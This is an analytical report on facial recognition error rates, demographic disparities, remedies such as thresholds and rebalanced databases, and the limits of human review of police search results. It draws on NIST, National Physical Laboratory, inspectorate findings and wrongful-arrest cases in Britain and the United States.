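Black women's share of the top candidates falls from 37% to 9% when the mix of people searched for matches the mix of people arrested. It would be 15% if the mix matched the national census. From examples like these, the laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for "can have a larger effect on equitability than algorithmic bias".

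This is right as a statement about numbers of people. With an even split, 34% of non-mated searches return somebody, and 1,000 such searches put about 126 Black women at the top of a list. With the arrest figures, only 13% return somebody. The number of Black women falls to about 12, while the number of white men rises from about 14 to 38.

But the disproportion is worse with the arrest figures, where Black women are about nine times as common among the top candidates as among the people searched for, up from about twice as common with an even split. White men are 69% of the people searched for but only 29% of the candidates. The software has not changed. At this threshold, a search for a Black woman who is not in the database still has a 72% chance of producing a false positive, compared with 8% for a white man who is not in it.

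Errors also cross between groups. Multiplying each group's FPIR by its share of arrests implies that white men would account for about 42% of the searches that return a stranger. Since white men are 29% of the top candidates, more than a quarter of the strangers returned in searches for white men must come from other groups. Such errors are rare in any single comparison, but they add up when most searches are for white men and each search makes 180,000 comparisons.

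The algorithm's error rate therefore still matters, despite the laboratory's remark. The number of false positives depends on whom police search for, how often the model confuses people, and who is in the database. When false positives are rare, halving a group's FMR roughly halves them, whatever the other two factors are. Arrest figures are also not a neutral starting point, since Black people account for about 10% of the arrests that the laboratory counted but 4% of the population in the census. If the make-up of searches is similar to that of arrests, a high FMR for Black people multiplies this existing difference.

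The 9% may be too high because the laboratory reweighted the searches but kept its balanced database. A real database probably holds a much smaller share of Black women, so fewer of them could appear as candidates. Nobody can calculate the real figure without knowing the make-up of both the police database and the searches.

The threshold also affects each group's share of the candidates. With evenly divided searches and no threshold, Black women were 20% of the top candidates and white men 13%, a much smaller gap than at 0.7. People aged 42 and over fell from 21% of the candidates with no threshold to 10% at 0.7. The laboratory points out that a threshold still reduces false positives for every group, so comparing only the shares would make the system with no threshold look better than it is.

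### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to balance the database, and Drozdowski and colleagues suggest doing this artificially, for instance with computer-generated faces. In the earlier example, adding 80,000 generated members of group B to the 90/10 database would raise A's FPIR from 0.91% to 0.99% and B's fivefold to the same level. The operator could discard matches with generated faces, but that would restore the original, unequal rates.

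Removing 80,000 real members of group A would give better numbers, since both rates would fall to 0.11%. But with a watchlist, the police would stop looking for people they had a reason to list. An operator can reasonably remove outdated or unjustified entries, but can't choose wanted people by sex and race to make the rates equal.

Balancing the database also doesn't equalize errors when the FMRs differ. With equal numbers of women and men, ArcFace still gave women more false positives. Equal rates would have required roughly three or four men in the database for every woman. The required ratio depends on the model, so the database would need changing again after a software upgrade.

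Drozdowski and colleagues also propose thresholds that vary with the demographic groups of the two faces. A stranger's group is difficult to know, and such thresholds can replace false positives with misses. In the Cognitec test, a threshold of 0.8 gave white women an FPIR of 0.1% and missed 1.4% of those in the database. For Black women, 0.85 still gave an FPIR of 1.2%, while 0.9 produced no false positives but missed 9.9%. A threshold that gave Black women the same FPIR as white women would therefore miss them at a higher rate than white women, possibly several times higher. Since FPIR depends on the database, the operator would also have to recalculate every group's threshold when the database's make-up changed.

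NIST recommends a simpler rule: set a single threshold that limits FPIR for the group where it is highest. The system then doesn't have to classify anyone by group, and every other group has fewer false positives than the limit allows. However, misses increase, and the increase may fall mainly on a different group. Raising Cognitec's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, would protect Black women from false positives but increase misses most for Black men. This is still the most practical rule for a system already in use, if the operator also measures misses.

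Changing the model could reduce the imbalance at its source. Howard and colleagues arranged the average scores between all 333 volunteers in a grid and used principal component analysis, which separates such data into patterns of variation. On average, 14 of the 333 patterns grouped people by race and sex. These patterns accounted for only about 10% of the variation in scores, which suggests that the algorithms distinguish people mostly by other features. A small shift in scores can still matter because false matches come from the highest scores.

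In *Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the scores without those patterns. Strangers of the same race and sex then no longer scored as far above other pairs of strangers. The scores of correct and wrong matches also moved closer together, so the change would reduce accuracy somewhat. The loss seemed tolerable for the best algorithm, which after the change still separated correct from wrong matches better than any of the other four did before it.

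Vemury and colleagues later applied the idea to the model itself. They took the feature vectors from two versions of ArcFace, found the components that grouped people by race and sex, and removed them. All five of their fairness measures improved, even for people whose photographs were not used to choose the components. The test on those people made only 36,864 comparisons at an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000, so its results rest on about 37 false matches. The measures also counted only false matches, so they do not show how many correct matches the altered models would lose.

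Removing these features can also raise the total number of errors. If false matches between groups became as common as those within them, the FPIR of both groups in the example would rise to 1%, whatever the make-up of the database. NIST notes that such a model could use a different threshold to lower its FMR. Removing the features therefore helps only if the model still finds enough of the right people at that stricter threshold.

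Choosing a better search algorithm for a new system avoids several of these trade-offs. Database make-up and search volumes multiply the model's FMR, so if that rate is very low for every pair of groups, they produce few errors in any group. Algorithms that keep FPIR steady as the database grows, some of which also have similar FPIRs across groups, may help further. A buyer would have to confirm this by running searches against a database with the same mix of people as the real one.

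## Who suffers from each error in each mode

An error rate measures how often a system goes wrong, but not whom the errors harm or how badly. At a British port, opposite errors can harm the same traveller. At an eGate, a rightful passport holder suffers if the system fails to match them to their passport. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* also provides for live watchlist cameras at ports, mainly to find people returning in breach of a deportation order. These cameras can harm that traveller by wrongly matching them to someone on the watchlist.

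Errors also differ in severity, which the total time lost does not measure. Suppose a gate with an FNMR of 1% checks a million rightful travellers and rejects 10,000 of them. If each loses five minutes, the total is about 830 hours, the same as if police wrongly held 83 people for ten hours each. Hardly anyone would call those outcomes equally bad, because a five-minute delay is a nuisance, while ten hours in a cell can lead to someone losing their job.

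No accepted scale exists for such comparisons. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups is tolerable in any biometric application. They suggested that a standard might weigh the actual consequences, which depend strongly on the application.

### The errors and the people they reach

The table covers the five deployment modes and the duplicate check, in which an agency searches its records to see whether someone applying for a visa or driving licence already has one under another name.

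| Use | Wrong person matched: who suffers | What can put it right | Right person missed: who suffers | What can put it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying a claimed identity | The system's owner, and the person whose identity the impostor used | Little, until someone notices the fraud | The rightful user | A second attempt, or a check by staff |
| Admission by database search | The system's owner, and the person recorded in the impostor's place | A check of documents, if staff make one | The rightful traveller | A check of documents, or fingerprints |
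| Live watchlist | The passer-by, and sometimes the listed person | An officer who compares the pictures or checks identity | Police, victims of crime, and any missing person on the list; a wanted person benefits | Nothing in the system, since nobody sees the miss |
| Street check by phone | The person stopped, and sometimes the person whose name comes up | Identity documents or fingerprints | The person stopped, who may have to go to a police station; a wanted person benefits | Another photograph, or fingerprints |
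| Investigative search | Someone in the database, who may become a suspect | A reviewer who rejects the match, or other evidence such as an alibi | The victim; the offender benefits | A better picture, or other evidence |
| Duplicate check | The applicant, and the person with the similar record | A review of both files | The agency; a fraudulent applicant benefits | Other fraud checks |

Grother and colleagues describe the basic pattern. In verification, a miss inconveniences the user and a false match threatens the owner's security. In fraud detection or surveillance, a false positive can lead to "a false accusation, detention or deportation", while a miss helps the person whose fraud goes undetected.

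Whether a miss helps the person sought depends on why police are looking for them. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* notes that watchlists can include missing or vulnerable people. If the system fails to recognize a missing 15-year-old, the child suffers from an error that would have helped a fugitive.

The same difference between groups can also help a group in one mode and hurt it in another. If a model gives one group higher scores in all comparisons, its members get through a passport gate more easily, but they can also use one another's passports more easily. On the street, unlisted members of the group get more false alerts, and listed members are more likely to be caught. The National Physical Laboratory recognises that people on a watchlist may object to being recognised more often than other groups. In its Corsight test, the system found a higher proportion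 of the listed Black men than of the listed white men, though the difference was not statistically significant. An engineer would consider the higher rate better, but a wanted Black man might reasonably object to being more likely to be caught than a wanted white man.

The laboratory considers false alerts a greater concern than misses for the people the system processes, because an officer may question them after an alert. This priority is sensible for passers-by, but it leaves out victims of crime, who may never walk past the camera and would want fewer misses.

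### When verification does serious harm

A second attempt can correct a false non-match caused by a turned head or a bad shadow, but not one that occurs because the stored photograph no longer looks like the person.

Two systems with the same FNMR of 1% can have very different effects on people who have to pass the check repeatedly. If 1% of genuine comparisons fail at random, many people are rejected once, but only one in a million fails three times in a row. If all the failures come from the 1% of people whose faces have changed since the stored photograph, those people fail every time and are shut out.

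Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, lost his work after repeated failures of this kind, according to Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission. He delivered food through Uber Eats, whose app asked couriers for selfies to confirm they were the registered account holders. In 2021 the company removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches". The commission supported his legal claim and announced a settlement in March 2024. It said he had been given no effective way to challenge the technology. Uber denied that automated face verification was the reason he lost access and said that people review such decisions. Because the case settled, no tribunal ruled on what had gone wrong.

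A single failed selfie delays a courier by a few seconds, but repeated failures can end the courier's income if a rule removes couriers after several of them. The FNMR doesn't show whether such a rule exists. A British traveller whom the gate rejects repeatedly can go to an officer, but someone applying for welfare payments from home may not have that option, and a week without money can mean missing rent.

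False matches in verification can also hurt people other than the system's owner. If a thief's face passes the check on a customer's bank account and the thief takes the money, the customer has to persuade the bank that somebody else passed the check. The bank's refund rules determine whether the bank or the customer bears the loss.

Organisations sometimes use verification as proof that a person took part in a transaction. Grother and colleagues call this purpose "non-repudiation", meaning that the person cannot later deny involvement, and give the example of authorising a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug. After a false match, the record would be evidence that the patient collected a drug that a stranger took, and the patient may find it difficult to disprove.

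A low FMR protects each customer but does not stop a thief with many stolen logins. Suppose a bank's FMR is 1 in 10,000 and a thief tries their own face once on each of 10,000 accounts. On average, one account opens, and the binomial formula gives a 63% chance that at least one does. The thief has in effect used the bank's verification system to run an identification search. A bank can block this by checking for the same face being tried on many accounts, but a one-to-one accuracy test would not show whether it does so.

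### People who are not in front of the camera

The National Physical Laboratory concludes that a false match in an investigative search does not directly affect the person in the probe image. The risk falls on people in the reference database, who could become potential suspects because they look like that person.

Most people whose photographs wrongly appear in search results will never know. The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, signed off in March 2026, reports that the force ran 7,745 retrospective searches in the first half of 2025 and passed 3,147 matches to investigators. At least 4,598 searches therefore gave investigators no match, though an operator may still have looked through a ranked list of faces in each. The harm to someone whose face the operator rejects is small, because a stranger has only looked at their custody photograph. The assessment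 acknowledges that a search may lead to arrest if the operator accepts a face, although a match alone does not justify one.

The force's main evidence that its algorithm is fair does not measure this risk. Among the safeguards for people in the database, the force lists a National Physical Laboratory result in which the right person came first in every search, so there was no difference between groups. But the people at risk are those whom a search returns when the right person is not in the database. Even with a perfect TPIR, groups can differ greatly in FPIR and in how often their members appear among the wrong candidates.

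A false match can also harm the person in the probe image. The Metropolitan Police also compares probe images with what it calls an Unresolved Crime Cache of images from unsolved cases, and it uses face searches to link offences. In two shoplifting investigations, such links contributed to charges against two suspects for a combined 104 thefts. If the software wrongly linked images of two unknown people, police who later identified one might also suspect that person of the other's thefts.

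When an investigative search misses the right person, the harm falls mostly on victims. The force describes a case in which a man exposed himself to a family outside their home, and security camera footage was the only evidence. A face search led to his arrest and conviction. If the search had missed him, the family might have waited much longer for an answer, and he could have done it again.

A live camera can also harm someone who is somewhere else. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false alert may record a listed person as present at a place they never visited. Police can correct the record if an officer stops the passer-by and establishes who they are, but the error may stand if the passer-by disappears into the crowd. Any wrong alerts among the unconfirmed ones that the Metropolitan Police logs as true would place a listed person somewhere they had not been. This could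 be serious for a registered sex offender with conditions on where they may go, since British police use live cameras to check whether offenders comply.

A false positive in a duplicate check puts two people at risk. It makes the files of two strangers look like one person with two names, and an investigator then has to work out which name is false. The applicant will notice a delay or a refusal, but the person with the older record may hear nothing until an official questions their licence or visa. A correct match can also cause harm, for example if an applicant changed their name after marrying and the agency treats the two names as fraud. More accurate software would not prevent that error, because the two photographs do show the same person.

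### Street checks by phone

A phone check combines features of a passport gate and a police search. The person is present, as at a gate, and can hold still for a second photograph. But an officer has chosen to stop them, and the software searches a police database instead of verifying the identity they give.

Under questioning in February 2026, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, disclosed a six-month Metropolitan Police pilot of handheld live facial recognition, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). Computer Weekly puts the cost at about £763,000 for around 100 devices. By 20 November, 100 officers were using the app on London's streets, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026). The app searches about one million custody photographs, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition* (2026), a face comparison vendor's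 summary of press reports.

Khan defends the app by arguing that officers can check someone's details on the spot instead of arresting them and taking them to a station. This benefits a person who has no identity documents and is in the database. It helps someone whom police have never held in custody much less, because the correct result for them is no match, which does not confirm the name they gave. Any name the app returns for them is wrong.

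With a database of a million photographs, the binomial formula gives an FPIR of almost 10% even if the FMR is only 1 in 10 million. Biometric Update's *London police transparency push raises more facial recognition concerns* reports that the app uses NEC's NeoFace software. In NIST's 2019 tests, some NEC algorithms kept FPIR nearly flat as the database grew, so the app's true FPIR could be far lower.

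The consequences of a false match depend on why police stopped the person. They might arrest someone on another person's warrant. In a milder example from the Home Office guide, officers used an app to find the name and address of a drunk man who could not speak, and took him home. With a false match, they would have taken him to a stranger's home.

Officers also decide who faces these risks. The human rights group Liberty, which CaraComp quotes, objects that the app adds the problems of face recognition to those of stop-and-search. If officers stop members of one group more often, that group will have more false matches even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

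US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the app Mobile Fortify to identify people and check their immigration status. During an operation in Oregon, which the AI Incident Database's *Mobile Fortify* dates to 15 October 2025, agents scanned a detained woman's face and the app returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* bases this account on testimony by a Customs and Border Protection official. It also reports that ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status.

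The two contradictory names revealed that something was wrong, but a person who gets one wrong name has no such warning to point to. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that, along with the name, agents can see the matched person's nationality and whether an immigration judge has decided that they should be deported.

The app's safeguards work better against misses than against false matches. According to a government privacy analysis summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, an agent can take fingerprints with the phone if the face search finds no match. A false match produces a name, so an agent following that sequence might never take the fingerprints that could expose the error.

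A passport or birth certificate ought to settle the matter, but Bennie Thompson, the leading Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, has warned that ICE gives the app's results more weight than birth certificates, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*. Thompson politically opposes the programme, and his warning alone does not establish how agents usually behave. If he is right, US citizens are at risk too. The government acknowledges in its own documents that agents may photograph them.

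### Consent, notice and appeal

Consent means little without a reasonable alternative. A phone owner can use a passcode instead of their face. At US airports, CBP lets citizens ask for a manual passport check, but its 2025 rule allows it to require photographs of foreign travellers. A courier can refuse to take a selfie only by giving up the work.

People on the street mostly cannot refuse a scan. The Department of Homeland Security states that ICE does not let people "decline or consent" to a Mobile Fortify scan, according to the advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026). CaraComp reports that London officers have to explain why they are taking a photograph but do not need permission. Police put up signs for live cameras, such as the temporary ones described in Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), and a pedestrian who reads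 the sign in time can take another route. Avoiding the cameras will be harder for people who live or work in London's West End, where the Metropolitan Police plans to mount permanent cameras on lampposts by the end of 2026, according to Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026).

For retrospective searches, the Metropolitan Police calls consent "impractical" and relies instead on the legal test of strict necessity. Police cannot ask an unknown suspect for permission. The argument is weaker for people in the database, whose names the police already have, though many would presumably refuse. The force publishes policies instead of notifying people individually, but these can lag behind events. When Khan disclosed the phone pilot, the force's website still said that it did not use the technology. That may have been true if no officer had yet used the app, but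 Londoners could not have learned from the website that a pilot was coming.

Whether people notice an error depends on the type of error. A traveller knows at once that a gate has rejected them. A bank customer learns of a false match only when money disappears. A passer-by learns of a false alert if an officer approaches, but not if the officer compares the two pictures and dismisses the match. Someone who becomes a suspect after a retrospective search may notice nothing until they are arrested, and even then may not learn that a face search came first.

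In Britain, people who do find out can complain to a data protection regulator, an equality regulator, an independent body that investigates the police, or the courts, according to the Home Office guide. The Metropolitan Police also accepts requests to see, correct or erase personal data, subject to exemptions for police work. The force rates the remaining risk as medium for the right to erasure and low for the other individual rights. If an operator finds no viable match and no further search is needed, the force deletes the probe image within 31 days. Deletion protects the person in the picture, but it may leave little for someone on the candidate list to ask about later.

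Courts can review a whole policy as well as a single mistake. Police Professional reported in June 2026 that a court had upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy for live deployments. In the United States, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer argues in 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* that Congress never authorised the department to use face recognition in this way. The digital rights group EFF and other organisations have demanded that the department shut down Mobile Fortify.

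These routes are slow compared with the harm. Manjang knew immediately that he had lost his account, and a public body supported him, but his case still took until 2024 to settle. A person facing deportation may have only days. Someone arrested after a retrospective search also cannot challenge the match if they have not been told about it. Police could reduce this problem by telling every suspect, at arrest or interview, when a face search has contributed to the case, and by giving the defence the probe image and the candidate list.

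## What human review of search results catches and misses

Police defend investigative searches mainly by pointing to the people who check the results. The software returns possible matches, a trained operator accepts one or rejects them all, and an investigator looks for other evidence before anyone makes an arrest. Laboratory tests measure only the software, but whether an innocent person is jailed also depends on the operator and the investigator.

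### A search that always returns somebody

In an investigative search with no match threshold, the software always fills the candidate list, so a search for someone who is not in the database returns only other people. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is therefore 100% however accurate the algorithm is, and only the person reviewing the list can conclude that it contains no match.

Reviewers may have to reach that conclusion most of the time. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reported 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, a rate of about 2%. Of those matches, 57 came from the 3,813 searches of the Police National Database and 24 from searches for images of child abuse. Suppose each of the 3,813 searches returned a list, and operators wrongly accepted a stranger from 1 list in 200. About 19 of the 57 leads would then have been wrong. The error rate is invented, and a threshold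 may have left some lists empty, but the example shows how a large share of a careful operator's leads can be wrong when correct ones are rare.

The share of leads that are right is roughly

(b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of searches in which the person is in the database, h is the share of those searches in which the reviewer picks the right person, and f is the share of the other searches in which the reviewer accepts a stranger. (The formula leaves out strangers whom the reviewer accepts when the right person is in the database.) The table uses 1,000 searches, with b at 10% and h at 70%.

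| Strangers accepted when the person is absent (f) | Right leads | Wrong leads | Leads that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 9 | 89% |
| 5% | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 20% | 70 | 180 | 28% |

Both h and f depend on the algorithm and the reviewer together, so a test of the algorithm alone measures neither. The algorithm determines how convincing the strangers on the list are, and the reviewer determines how often a convincing stranger is accepted as a match.

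### Why review might make the machine's errors tolerable

The argument for relying on human review assumes that reviewers can tell a lookalike from the right person, that they judge for themselves rather than follow the machine, and that police look for other evidence before they act on a match. The last assumption is part of New York Police Department (NYPD) policy, which calls a match "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest", as quoted in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). Probable cause is the level of evidence that American police need to arrest someone.

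If all three premises hold, fewer errors remain after each step. Suppose a reviewer accepts a stranger from 5% of the lists that contain only strangers, and investigators then fail to clear 5% of those people. Then 1 in 400 of these lists would lead to action against an innocent person, provided that the people the reviewer wrongly accepts are no harder to clear than anyone else. If the investigation consists of showing the same face to a witness, the figure could be much closer to 1 in 20.

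### Telling lookalikes apart

Professional reviewers make many mistakes with the lists that search software produces. Argueta and colleagues summarise an experiment by White and others in which professional facial examiners compared a picture with the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million passport photographs. The examiners achieved about 70% correct detection.

Heyer and others tested Australian government face examiners on lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. With longer lists, the examiners accepted more wrong faces and found fewer of the right ones. Faster judgments were more accurate, perhaps because easy decisions take less time, so giving reviewers more time may not help. Real lists can be even longer. When Michigan police searched for a shoplifting suspect and wrongly identified Robert Williams, the examiner had a list of 243 images.

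A more accurate algorithm can make the reviewer's task even harder. Clothier and others compared lists from older software with lists from newer software based on deep learning. Reviewers using the newer lists were less likely to pick the right person when that person was on the list, and less likely to reject everyone when that person was not.

The likely reason is that a weak algorithm makes obvious mistakes. It may give a stranger a high score because the two photographs have similar lighting or show the head at a similar angle, and a reviewer can dismiss that face at a glance. A strong algorithm depends less on lighting and angle and more on the features that distinguish one face from another. A careful reviewer examines the same features, so the algorithm's mistakes are harder to spot. If the right person is in the database, the strong algorithm is more likely to put them near the top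 of the list, which may outweigh the extra difficulty for the reviewer. If the person is absent, the reviewer faces that difficulty without the benefit, because the list contains only other people who look like them.

More accurate software makes fewer of some errors, but in a search without a threshold it can still return strangers, and it may make them harder for reviewers to reject. This complicates the common defence that newer software is more accurate. In November 2023, for example, the NYPD revised the part of its *Facial Recognition: Impact & Use Policy* that deals with unequal effects on different groups, to reflect "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology".

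Software could do more to help reviewers recognise when the person in the probe image is not in the database. Argueta and colleagues mention research suggesting that this may be the case if the top-ranked person's other photographs do not also rank near the top. This check does not work when the database has only one photograph of the top-ranked person.

### Whether the reviewer gives a second opinion

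Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. A reviewer who sees a face ranked first with a high score has a reason to accept it before comparing any features. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, says people tend to believe a computer once it has named someone, and then look for supporting evidence.

The Williams case shows that reviewers do not always choose the top-ranked face, because the examiner picked the ninth on the list. But the examiner could choose only from the 243 images that the software had selected from a database of about 49 million.

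Hiding the ranks and scores would remove one source of influence on the reviewer, but the reviewer and the software would still tend to make the same mistakes because both rely on resemblance. If a stranger looks very much like the person in a blurred security camera picture, the software is likely to rank that stranger highly and the reviewer is likely to accept them. Additional reviewers can catch careless mistakes, but they see the same two pictures and cannot recover detail missing from the blurred one.

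Evidence other than facial resemblance, such as a person's height, a phone's location or a work record, can catch false matches that reviewers miss when they compare faces. This evidence doesn't depend on how much two faces look alike, so it is no more likely to wrongly implicate an innocent lookalike than any other innocent person.

### Lineups built around the machine's choice

American police often follow a face search with a photo lineup, in which a witness views the suspect's photo among photos of people known to be innocent, called fillers. The lineup seems to provide separate evidence because it relies on the witness's memory of the crime rather than on the software. In a July 2026 study, Argueta and colleagues tested lineups in which the suspect was an innocent person whom the software had found in a large database.

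The participants were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Instead of witnessing a crime, each student studied a photograph of a man and then sorted eight other photographs into two piles, four of the same man and four of similar-looking men. Students who made a mistake had to keep trying until the piles were right. After a short break, each student looked at six faces one at a time and said whether each was the man they had studied. Each student did the whole task for six different men.

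Some lineups contained the right man and five fillers. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger the ArcFace model found in a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. Each man's five fillers stayed the same. They were the 21st to 25th most similar faces in the 5,000-photograph database, apart from any the researchers removed for conspicuous marks such as scars.

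| Suspect in the lineup | Students chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Top stranger from 500 images | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Top stranger from 5,000 images | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Top stranger from 24,000 images | 20% | 42% | 38% |

In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect should attract no more of the mistaken choices than any filler, or about one in six. The strangers from the two smaller databases attracted one in five, and those from the largest attracted almost one in three.

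The results also show how a larger database weakens a witness's identification as evidence. Students chose the right man almost seven times as often as the innocent stranger with the smallest database, but less than three times as often with the largest. If an investigator initially thinks the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the witness then picks him, the chance of guilt rises to 87% with the smallest database but only 73% with the largest. The witness behaves the same way in both cases, but an innocent suspect from the largest database looks more like the culprit, which is why the software chose him.

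The size of this effect is uncertain. The lineups for the largest database used only six strangers, whom students chose 21 times, so one or two very convincing faces could account for much of the increase. The statistical tests treated every lineup as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers also tested the largest database only in the second phase, with two replacement suspects and photographs from a later release of the collection. There was practically no increase between 500 and 5,000 images.

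The paper also concludes that larger databases make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence was 5.8 out of 10 with the smallest database, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. Only the difference between the middle and largest databases was statistically significant, and the averages include students who chose a filler.

Mistaken identifications could be more or less common in real cases than in the experiment. A witness may see a stranger for a few seconds and view the lineup weeks later, whereas the students had studied clear photographs only minutes before. Police databases can also be thousands of times larger than the experiment's. But no examiner checked the strangers before they went into the experiment's lineups. The researchers doubt that an examiner would change their overall conclusion, because the top candidates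 from a larger database all look more like the culprit. However, an examiner who rejects every candidate prevents the lineup. Review would probably lead to fewer lineups with an innocent suspect, but the innocent suspects who remained would look enough like the culprit to have fooled an examiner too.

The students' comments suggest another weakness. Many used hairstyle as a main clue, and some rejected genuine photographs of a man because his hair had changed. A witness who relies on hair could rule out the right person or pick a stranger with a similar haircut, and an old photograph makes both mistakes more likely.

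### Arrests of the wrong person

Argueta and colleagues name nine people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a face search and a witness's mistaken choice from a lineup. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention pregnancy. The search had returned an old booking photograph. Police put an even older driving licence photograph in the lineup, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked it. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

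Trevis Williams, another of the nine, is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and by his account the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6. NYPD officers arrested him in April 2025 over public lewdness in Manhattan, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. He spent two days in custody. His lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, says prosecutors continued the case even after the defence showed them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed, but Williams says he still thinks about how close he came to having to register as a sex offender.

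Police could have found reason to doubt both arrests by checking a visible pregnancy and an eight-inch difference in height against the witness's description, which takes no skill in comparing faces. These cases are therefore the strongest counterexamples to the premise that police look for other evidence before acting.

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated the search results themselves as grounds for arrest, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026). When police treat a candidate list as probable cause, an innocent person's only remaining protection is the operator's judgment of the faces.

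No one can calculate how often this happens. The Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in New York in the last five years, very few compared with the tens of thousands of searches that police there run. But a defence organisation can count only the cases it learns about. Defendants who never find out about a search cannot report it, and the count also leaves out innocent people who plead guilty to get out of jail.

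### What British inspectors found

Britain formally divides the work between the trained operator and the investigating officer, who is supposed to check any match and consider the other evidence. In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported on how this division works in practice.

Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to the report, which Bot Mutiny quotes from the Guardian's coverage. Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should no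 longer be in the database could still appear on a candidate list.

The inspectors described the cases of excessive reliance as few, and these findings do not show that most investigators ignore the rules. But a small proportion can still involve many people. According to a CaraComp article on the inspection, British police ran 291,341 searches, about a year's worth at the government's reported rate of 25,000 a month.

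The findings also expose a gap in the government's main safeguard. After the National Physical Laboratory found unequal error rates in the database software, police reissued training and guidance to remind trained users how to keep the bias from influencing investigations. But the mistake of treating a lead as evidence was made by investigators, who receive a face after a trained user has passed it on. A user who follows every instruction and passes on a plausible face with the right warning still has no control over what the investigator does with it.

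Data protection audits suggest a similar weakness. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office audited five police forces and found lower compliance in retrospective searches than in live use. Live use attracts far more public attention than retrospective searches do.

### What New York's inspector general found

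In New York, many searches did not receive all the available review. The city's Department of Investigation, whose staff include an inspector general for the NYPD, published a report on 17 November 2026. According to CaraComp's summary of press reports, the NYPD's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face searches in 2025, and nearly 9,000 of them, about a third, went ahead without a supervisor's review. The person running a search would normally look at the results, but in these cases no second person was there to catch that person's mistakes.

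Investigators had also searched with photographs of celebrities instead of the suspect, which NYPD policy forbids. The software then looks for people who resemble the celebrity, so however accurate it is, its results can be no more reliable than someone's impression that the suspect looks like that celebrity. No accuracy test covers this practice, because testers know who is in their probe images.

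The policy also limits which photographs police may search. Officers normally send a picture to the Facial Identification Section, which compares it with arrest and parole photographs, and searching images outside that collection requires approval, according to a Legal Aid Society letter (2025) asking the inspector general to investigate. These limits protect people only if somebody checks the searches and records them. The inspector general found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, and made 17 recommendations.

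Despite its criticisms, the inspector general's report found the NYPD largely in compliance with the city's surveillance technology law, according to The Chief. The law requires police to publish policies on how they use the technology. A department can therefore meet its duty to publish rules even when its officers break some of them. The NYPD says it is reviewing the report.

### What police and governments reply

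Police cite serious crimes that these searches helped to solve. In one British case, several men forced their way into a vulnerable woman's home and one of them assaulted her. A face search produced an identification within ten minutes, and police arrested a man within a day. In another, a search identified Phillip Thompson, who admitted burgling 79 properties and received a prison sentence of seven years and one month. Northumbria Police made 19 arrests after using searches to help identify people who took part in the disorder after the 2024 Southport killings.

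HMICFRS urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update, which reported more than 250,000 searches in 2024. This is consistent with its later criticism, since a valuable tool can still be badly supervised. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' report, the government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of such technology. A watchdog with access to case files could trace what happened after each match, which outsiders cannot do.

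*Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the position of the American campaign group EFF that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use, whether or not it is accurate. EFF does not accept that better safeguards would be enough, partly because it objects to the surveillance itself, which no improvement in human review could address.

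Successful cases show that searches can find offenders, but neither they nor the number of matches shows how many wrong people the same process picks out. London's Metropolitan Police passed on matches from about 41% of its retrospective searches in the first half of 2025, compared with 1.5% for Scottish searches of the Police National Database. London may have better pictures or a more suitable database, or its operators may accept faces more readily. To tell these explanations apart, a force would have to record whether later evidence confirmed or disproved each match it passed on.

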